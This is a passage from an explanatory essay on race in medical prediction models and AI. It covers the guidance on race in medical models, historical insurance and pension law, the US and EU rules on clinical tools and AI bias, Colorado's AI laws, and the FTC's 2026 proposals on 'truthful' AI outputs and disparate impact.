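Surveys are good evidence of whether patients would accept a use of race and whether it might make them trust their doctors less. In diabetes screening, for example, using race has a small average benefit, which could disappear if it drove away even a few high-risk patients. Respondents who say they are uncomfortable would not necessarily stay away, but the survey results suggest that doctors could reduce the risk by explaining why they ask about race.

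Surveys cannot show whether a use of race is right. Diao and colleagues say that patients' preferences are not enough to justify including or excluding it, and that accuracy, equity and outcomes matter too. Most people could be comfortable with a calculator that underestimates Black women's risk, especially if they don't know about the error. A national majority may also consist mostly of people it would not harm. A minority's discomfort doesn't make a helpful calculator wrong to use, but it is a reason to let those patients leave race out.

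Majority opinion among professionals has the same limits. Brems and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which most doctors favoured race-specific lung equations, taken before the American Thoracic Society recommended against them. Some doctors may have changed their minds because of new evidence and others because of the recommendation, and survey percentages do not show how many did so for each reason.

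### Tests that the guidance shares

Were, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health*, go through each stage of building a medical model. Their general rule is that developers should include race only when it can make the model fairer and they clearly understand what it represents in the data. Their more specific advice includes five tests:

- **Purpose:** Developers should decide what the model is for and what race does in it, and should not use race as a substitute for genetic information.
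- **Benefit:** They should compare the risks and benefits for each racial group, and compare the model with other proven ways of helping.
- **Better variables:** They should ask whether facts such as income, location or language could replace race or add to it. In one study of deaths in hospital, predictions for Black patients improved when researchers added this kind of information.
- **Involvement:** They should work with the affected communities before, during and after the model's introduction.
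- **Monitoring:** Hospitals should try the model on their own patients without showing doctors the results, then keep checking its performance for each group once it is in use.

In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) calls on health system leaders to set up oversight before they deploy AI, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. He also gives criteria for keeping race or ancestry in a model, so he does not recommend removing them in every case.

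Britain's NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body, emphasises involving patients and communities early (*Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI*, 2026). It also wants anti-racism requirements to be compulsory across AI in the health service, according to *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* (Bone, 2026).

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and medicine, addressed the subject in two 2024 reports. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* for the view that an algorithm can worsen or reduce disparities whether or not it uses race. According to Were and colleagues, *Ending Unequal Treatment* recommends that the government make sure algorithms are equally valid and accurate for everyone.

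When a disease is more common in one group than another, a model usually cannot be equally accurate for both by every measure. Recognising this, Were and colleagues advise developers to choose a measure of fairness that suits how the model will be used.

### Applying the tests to mammograms

These tests leave a lot to judgement, as the example of a race-specific age for a first mammogram shows. Chen and colleagues calculated that, for an average starting age of 40, Black women would start at 34 and white women at 41.

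The proposal's clear purpose is for every group to start screening at the same risk of dying from breast cancer. A health system might instead want to prevent as many deaths as possible, or to narrow the gap between Black and white women, and each aim could lead to different starting ages. The guidance requires a purpose but doesn't specify which is best.

Evidence of benefit is weaker because no trial has enrolled women as young as 34, so the proposal fails if the test requires trials but might pass if simulations are enough. Were and colleagues would also want the health system to compare earlier mammograms with alternatives. Faster follow-up after an abnormal scan might save more Black women's lives without exposing healthy women to extra false alarms.

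The later starting ages for other groups raise a separate problem. Were and colleagues endorse the principle that AI should "level up, and not level down", which seems to favour starting screening earlier for Black women without delaying it for anyone else. A supporter of the full proposal could reply that starting later isn't a loss for low-risk women because it spares them unnecessary tests. The principle does not settle whether fewer mammograms are better or worse for these women.

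No variable is clearly better than race yet. A family history or a known genetic mutation is more informative about an individual woman's risk than her race, but many women lack complete information about either. Breast density is also useful, but doctors measure it on a mammogram, so a woman who has never had one won't know hers. Even the risk calculator developed from Black women's data is only modestly accurate for women under 40. The guidance does not specify how good a substitute must be before it should replace race.

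Involving the women affected would help with practical problems. For example, a woman with a Black mother and a white father could start at 34 or 41, depending on which box she ticks, and women in her position could say whether they would prefer to choose for themselves. But the women consulted may not agree. If Black women's views resemble those of Black adults generally, about three in ten would rather doctors left race out. Were and colleagues recommend seeking consensus when groups' interests conflict, but do not say what to do if that fails or if members of the same group disagree.

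Monitoring would be slow if it relied on deaths. At national rates, a clinic with 1,000 Black patients in their forties would expect about one breast cancer death every four years, and fewer among women in their thirties. The clinic could learn faster from false alarms, the stage of the cancers it finds and how long women wait for treatment. It would have to decide in advance which results would lead it to change the starting age, because the guidance sets no threshold.

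## How law has treated accurate group statistics

Hospitals and developers can ignore expert guidance, but they must obey laws against discrimination. Courts and legislatures have argued about the use of accurate group statistics for well over a century, mostly in disputes over insurance and pensions. Newer rules cover medical software and AI, and Americans are arguing about whether some of these rules make AI models less truthful.

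### Race and life insurance

In 1881 Prudential, an American life insurer that sold small policies to working families, decided to pay a third less on Black adults' policies than on white adults' for the same weekly premium. It justified this by citing higher death rates among Black Americans. Massachusetts outlawed the practice in 1884, and several other northern states soon followed. These laws mostly regulated what insurers charged and paid, and did not require them to seek Black customers, so Prudential and some of its competitors largely stopped selling to Black people.

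Frederick Hoffman, Prudential's statistician, defended this refusal on scientific grounds in *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896). His mortality tables showed Black Americans dying at much higher rates than white Americans, especially from tuberculosis. The gap was real, but Hoffman blamed inherited racial traits rather than living conditions, and predicted that the Black population would eventually die out. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois replied the next year that some largely white cities abroad had death rates as high as those of Black people in American cities.

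Hoffman needed his theory to argue that the mortality gap was permanent and that Black people were not worth insuring at all. He could have justified higher premiums without it, because an insurer can set a price without knowing why people die. He was wrong that the gap was permanent. Life expectancy at birth was about 15 years shorter for Black Americans than for white Americans in 1900, and about four years shorter in 2019. The refusals to insure also compounded earlier injustices, because a Black family that could not buy a policy was poorer when a parent died.

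Race-based pricing continued long after Hoffman's book. Some insurers sold burial policies to Black customers at higher prices until the 1960s, and kept collecting the higher premiums on those policies for decades afterwards. In 2000 one of these insurers, American General, agreed to a $206 million settlement.

### Women's pensions

The leading American case on accurate group statistics is *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department paid retired men and women the same monthly pension. Women live longer on average, so the department expected their pensions to cost more, and it took 14.84% more from women's pay than from men's to fund them. The Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination.

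Justice Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, accepted that women live longer on average. But many women die younger than the average man, and they would have paid more throughout their careers for no extra benefit. He reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer may not treat a woman worse because of a fact about women in general that may not be true of her. Lawyers call this disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex.

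Suppose a pension pays $10,000 a year, and men collect it for 15 years on average and women for 18. Ignoring interest, the average man's pension costs $150,000 and the average woman's costs $180,000. If the fund charges each person the average cost for their sex, a woman who dies after ten years of retirement has paid $180,000 for $100,000 of benefits, while a man who dies at the same point has paid $150,000 for the same benefits. If the fund has equal numbers of men and women and charges everyone $165,000, each man pays $15,000 more than the average man's pension costs.

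The department thought it unfair to make men subsidise women in this way. Stevens replied that insurance always involves subsidies, as when healthy people subsidise unhealthy people, and that some seem fairer than others only because people are used to them. He added that the department's argument would also allow employers to charge by race, since life expectancy differs by race. In a footnote, he suggested that part of the gap in life expectancy between men and women might come from men's heavier smoking.

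The ruling still allowed some uses of the statistic. A pension fund could consider how many men and women it covered when estimating its total costs. An employer could give every retiree the same lump sum to spend on whatever pension an insurer would sell them. But in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Court extended its reasoning to an employer's plan in which women paid in as much as men and got smaller monthly payments.

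By the same reasoning, an employer whose life insurance plan charged Black women an extra $7.40 a year because of their higher breast cancer mortality could not defend itself by proving that the amount was accurate.

### The European ruling on insurance

A 2004 European Union directive barred insurers from using sex to set individual customers' premiums and benefits, but let governments exempt insurers where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged the exemption, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, effective December 2012.

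The Court mainly objected that the directive was inconsistent. It was supposed to achieve equal treatment of men and women in insurance, but its exemption had no end date, so governments could have kept unequal prices forever. The Court did not need to decide whether the insurers' statistics were accurate. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the Court, had argued more broadly that insurers used sex as a convenient proxy for habits and working conditions that were harder to measure, and she compared this to using race.

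The ruling ended a discount for young women, who had paid less than young men for car insurance because they had fewer serious accidents on average. A careful young woman could reasonably complain that she now pays partly for young men's crashes. Insurers can partly address this complaint by pricing on mileage or on how a person drives, which are better evidence of an individual's risk than sex is.

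The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still let insurers consider some medical differences between men and women. For example, an insurer may consider a customer's sex when interpreting a family history of breast cancer, because that history means more for a woman's health than for a man's, but the insurer may not charge women more simply for being women.

### Decision tools in American hospitals

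Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, sex, age, disability and some other traits. A US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rule in the Federal Register (2024) sets out how the ban applies to medical formulas and AI. The rule covers "patient care decision support tools", which can be anything from software to a paper triage flowchart, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*.

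Hospitals must not discriminate through their use of these tools. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* summarises this as a duty to identify and mitigate discrimination. What counts as reasonable depends on circumstances such as the hospital's size and what the tool's developer has told it.

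The rule does not ban race as an input. A hospital that uses the calculator for advanced breast cancer would have to notice that it includes race and consider how that affects patients. The hospital might then keep race, because the version without it underestimates Black women's risk.

The duty to look for problem tools applies only to tools that use a protected trait as an input. The care programme software that predicted patients' costs did not use race, so a hospital that checked which of its tools used race would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination still covers such software, but the hospital would have to find the problem another way, such as by comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score are.

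These provisions are still in force after *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, in which a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity. HHS (2026) announced in June that the rule's core protections remain in effect, and the list of cancelled provisions in the Federal Register (2026) does not include the one on decision tools.

### Checking for bias in Europe

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many medical devices, and AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them.

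A developer can't easily check whether a model works equally well for Black and white patients without knowing which patients are Black. But European data protection law treats race as sensitive and restricts its use. Amendments published on 24 July 2026, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes, deal with this conflict. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a new Article 4a allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias under several conditions:

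- It must be strictly necessary, so synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough.
- The developer must keep the data secure and limit its reuse.
- The developer must delete the data after correcting the bias.

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that the amendments extend this permission to developers and users of all AI systems and models. The European Commission had wanted to require only that use of the data be "necessary", but lawmakers restored the stricter test.

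This separates using race to test a model from using it to make decisions, which seems sensible. A hospital could record patients' race to check whether a mammogram program misses more cancers in Black women, even if the program never receives that information. The deletion requirement is more awkward. A program that works well for everyone today may do worse after the hospital buys new scanners, and the hospital would then need to collect the data again.

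The Act also leaves developers to work out which differences count as bias. Higher mortality among Black women is useful information in a survival forecast, but an insurer that used it to set prices could be discriminating illegally. Regulators will take time to clarify this, partly because the amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

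### Colorado's two AI laws

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, was among the broadest US state laws on AI and discrimination. It required companies to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" when they used AI for important decisions about people, such as whether to hire or insure them. The term included disparate impact, where a neutral rule burdens one group more than another.

The law never took effect. Businesses criticised it, the AI company xAI challenged it in court, and the US Justice Department joined the case against it. In May 2026, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) compares the two.

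| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Existing state discrimination law applies |
| Companies that use AI for decisions | Must assess its impact and keep a written risk policy | No longer have to do either |
| People who get a bad result | Can correct their data, among other rights | Can correct their data and ask for a human review |
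| What developers must disclose | Includes known or foreseeable risks of discrimination | Includes intended uses, types of training data and limitations |
| Start date | Replaced before it took effect | 1 January 2027 |

Under the new law, developers and the companies that use their systems share liability for illegal discrimination according to how responsible each was. A developer is not liable if a customer discriminates by using the system in a way the developer did not intend. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

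Other states have made different choices. Texas's AI law requires proof of intent for a discrimination claim. In Connecticut, an employer accused of discrimination cannot defend itself by saying that software made the decision, but courts can consider any bias testing it did on the software.

### The federal proposal on "truthful outputs"

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, warned that Colorado's original law could "force AI models to produce false results". It directed the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to models' "truthful outputs".

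The FTC responded in July 2026 by proposing its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which its commissioners voted 2–0 to publish (FTC, 2026). The public could comment until 31 July, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August.

The FTC's argument, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) and Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) set it out, has roughly five steps:

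1. AI companies tell consumers, directly or by implication, that their models try to give accurate and useful answers.
2. Consumers reasonably expect the models to do this.
3. A company that secretly steers its model towards some other goal misleads those consumers.
4. Federal law bans deceiving consumers, so the steering can be illegal even if the company did it to comply with a state law.
5. A state law that required companies to deceive consumers would conflict with federal law, which would override it.

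For example, the FTC imagines a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary mistakes caused by the technology's limits would not count as deception. A company could also avoid liability by telling users about its model's other aims, but the disclosure would have to be prominent, and a line in the terms of service might not be enough.

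The idea behind the proposal is reasonable. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question usually can't tell whether the developer has adjusted the answer, and a hidden adjustment could do harm. Researchers who told models to be unbiased have received answers that deny true differences between groups. If a developer deliberately built a chatbot to give such answers, a young Black woman with a lump might hear that her race makes no difference to her risk. Telling users about such adjustments would at least let them look elsewhere.

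State laws could also lead developers to make these adjustments, because a developer that might be liable for its customers' discrimination may weaken its model's answers as a precaution. The FTC thinks that even Colorado's revised law creates this pressure, though the exemption for unintended uses should reduce it. The Cato Institute agrees that state AI laws raise free speech problems, but it urges the FTC to use its own powers sparingly, because otherwise federal regulators would decide what makes a model accurate.

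### What consumers expect

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, and several other groups have sent detailed objections. One objection is that the FTC has little evidence of what consumers expect. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents people on low incomes, points out that the FTC relied on a news report about a single study, in which 91% of one company's users did not fact-check its model's output. The study could not detect any checks they made outside the conversation. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 76% of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever.

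The poll doesn't quite refute the FTC, because people can doubt a chatbot's answers and still expect the company behind it to be trying to get them right.

A stronger objection is that people also expect companies to obey the law. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that someone who applies for a home, a loan or a job expects not to face illegal discrimination. If so, a company that changes its model to prevent discrimination is doing what the applicant expects.

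Part of the disagreement is about whose expectations count. When a landlord uses software to screen tenants, the landlord is the user, but the result also affects the applicant. The FTC's proposal is mostly about users. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, replies that the FTC has long counted people subject to a business practice as consumers, including workers whom an employer's software evaluates. A landlord might want the most predictive score available, but the applicant wants a legal one, and a landlord who understands housing law should too.

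### Whether correcting bias makes a model less accurate

In its comments, the National Consumer Law Center also disputes that removing bias distorts a model's results. It argues that models learn from data that leave some people out or label them wrongly, and that correcting these problems makes the models more accurate. The care programme software that treated low spending as a sign of good health is a clear example.

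The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men for jobs more often than women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Whether correcting this made the algorithm more accurate depends on what it was supposed to predict. The correction would help an employer find the best-qualified people, but might make the algorithm worse at predicting who would apply.

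Some fairness adjustments reduce accuracy, such as altering well-calibrated scores to equalise error rates between groups with different base rates. The FTC's concern therefore makes sense for a company that makes such an adjustment and hides it, but the FTC is wrong if it means that correcting bias generally distorts results.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) make the more basic objection that no model has an unaltered, truthful state to return to. Developers choose what text to train on and which answers to reward, and a model without this training would not reliably answer questions. This is a good argument against treating a model's first output as the truth, but people can still check a particular answer against the facts.

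### Speech and state law

The ACLU thinks the FTC has its priorities almost backwards. It argues that a developer's choices about what a chatbot should say are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's, so the First Amendment protects them even if the government considers them ideological. But it considers deciding whom to hire or house to be conduct, which governments may regulate whether a person or a program makes the decision. The ACLU's view therefore allows a state to forbid a discriminatory hiring score, but calls for the FTC to be very cautious about policing what chatbots say. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting only misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

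Kevin Moriarty, a privacy lawyer, doubts that the proposal is as broad as its rhetoric suggests. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), he notes that the FTC's legal analysis concerns companies' claims about their models, not the models' outputs. A company could therefore build a chatbot with an openly progressive slant, as long as it did not present the chatbot as neutral.

Moriarty also finds the argument for overriding state law weak, because a company could obey both Colorado's law and the FTC by correcting its model for bias and telling users it had done so. EPIC adds that only Congress can decide to override state AI laws in general, and that it has so far declined to. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on enforcing those laws.

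Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC could argue that laws like Colorado's pressure developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. A long warning about how a model weighs thousands of inputs may be useless to a user. But this seems to be a reason to work out what a good disclosure looks like before concluding that the state law has to be set aside.

### The August statement on disparate impact

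In August 2026 the FTC announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims of any kind. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, the FTC argues that the laws it enforces do not authorise these claims, and that companies can reliably protect themselves from them only by balancing their results by race, which is itself discrimination. It also argues that because nearly every policy affects some groups more than others, there is no clear limit to what officials could challenge.

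The FTC also quotes Justice Thomas's complaint that supporters of disparate-impact claims blame institutions for disparities that began outside them. The disparities that AI models learn often did begin outside the institutions that use the models. A lender, for example, did not create the segregation that lowered an applicant's credit score. But someone who accepts Hellman's argument about compounding injustice could agree with Thomas about where the disparity came from and still object to the lender's decision.

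The FTC's statement has limited legal reach. The agency says the statement does not override other federal, state or local laws, and the FTC will still bring disparate-treatment claims against lenders. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and that neither the president nor an agency can repeal it. However, according to a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that the FTC cites, the government cannot constitutionally coerce employers into decisions motivated by race.

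Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* treats the two FTC statements as parts of one attack on civil rights enforcement. Together, they would give companies less reason to narrow racial gaps in their models' results. The FTC would not pursue a lender just because its race-blind model turned away many more Black applicants than white applicants. But it might pursue the model's developer for deception if the developer adjusted the model to narrow that gap without disclosing the change. Neither statement would make it legal to use race openly to set someone's interest rate, however well race predicted repayment.

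### Three kinds of output

Arnold & Porter expect AI companies to complain that the FTC has not clearly defined "accuracy" or "truthfulness". The lack of clear definitions matters more for some kinds of output than for others.

Death records show that Black women die of breast cancer at a higher rate than white women. Training a chatbot to deny this would make it less truthful, and the FTC's proposal fits this case well. But Colorado's laws would not require the denial, because they cover decisions about people in areas such as employment and health care, not answers to general factual questions. A chatbot could also add that worse insurance explains part of the gap without distorting the facts, since the data support that too.

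A risk estimate is harder to call true or false, because it depends on the information used. Suppose 2% of women of a certain age will develop a disease, but 3% of those with a family history of it will. For a woman with a family history, a calculator that uses only her age will give a risk of 2%, and one that also uses family history will give 3%. Both calculators are working correctly, though the second is more useful to her.

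Suppose a developer removes race from a cancer calculator because it fears a lawsuit. If the new version greatly underestimates Black women's risk and the developer doesn't tell doctors, the doctors have good reason to feel deceived. But if the developer replaces race with a laboratory test that predicts the disease at least as well for every group, the calculator loses no accuracy. To tell these cases apart, the FTC would need to know which outcome the calculator predicts and how well it does so for each group, not just that the developer changed the output.

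The idea of a truthful output is hardest to apply to a hiring score. Suppose a man and a woman would do a job equally well. An employer's software was trained on past ratings by managers who rated women five points lower than men for the same work, so it gives the man 80 and the woman 75. Both scores accurately predict the managers' ratings, but the woman's score underestimates how well she would do the job. If the developer retrains the software on a better measure of performance and both applicants get 80, the scores predict job performance more accurately, though they predict the ratings less accurately. Most employers would probably say they wanted to predict job performance.

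The developer could get the same result for these two applicants by adding five points to every woman's score. But since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting employment test results by race or sex, and the ban probably covers many AI scores too. Retraining the software on a better outcome measure is legally safer and avoids giving extra points to women whose managers rated them fairly.

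An accurate hiring score can also be illegal. If women of childbearing age left their jobs more often than other employees, software that used applicants' sex might predict departures better. Under *Manhart*, an employer could not lower women's scores for this reason, even if it proved that the prediction was accurate.

If the software instead ignored sex but marked down people with gaps in their careers, it could still reject more women than men. Under Title VII's disparate-impact rule, the employer would then have to show that the score was job-related and necessary for the business. Applicants have also begun to bring such claims against software companies. The ACLU cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court let a man pursue a disparate-impact claim after employers using Workday's screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Accuracy can help the defence in such cases,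 but only if the score accurately predicts how well people would do the job.
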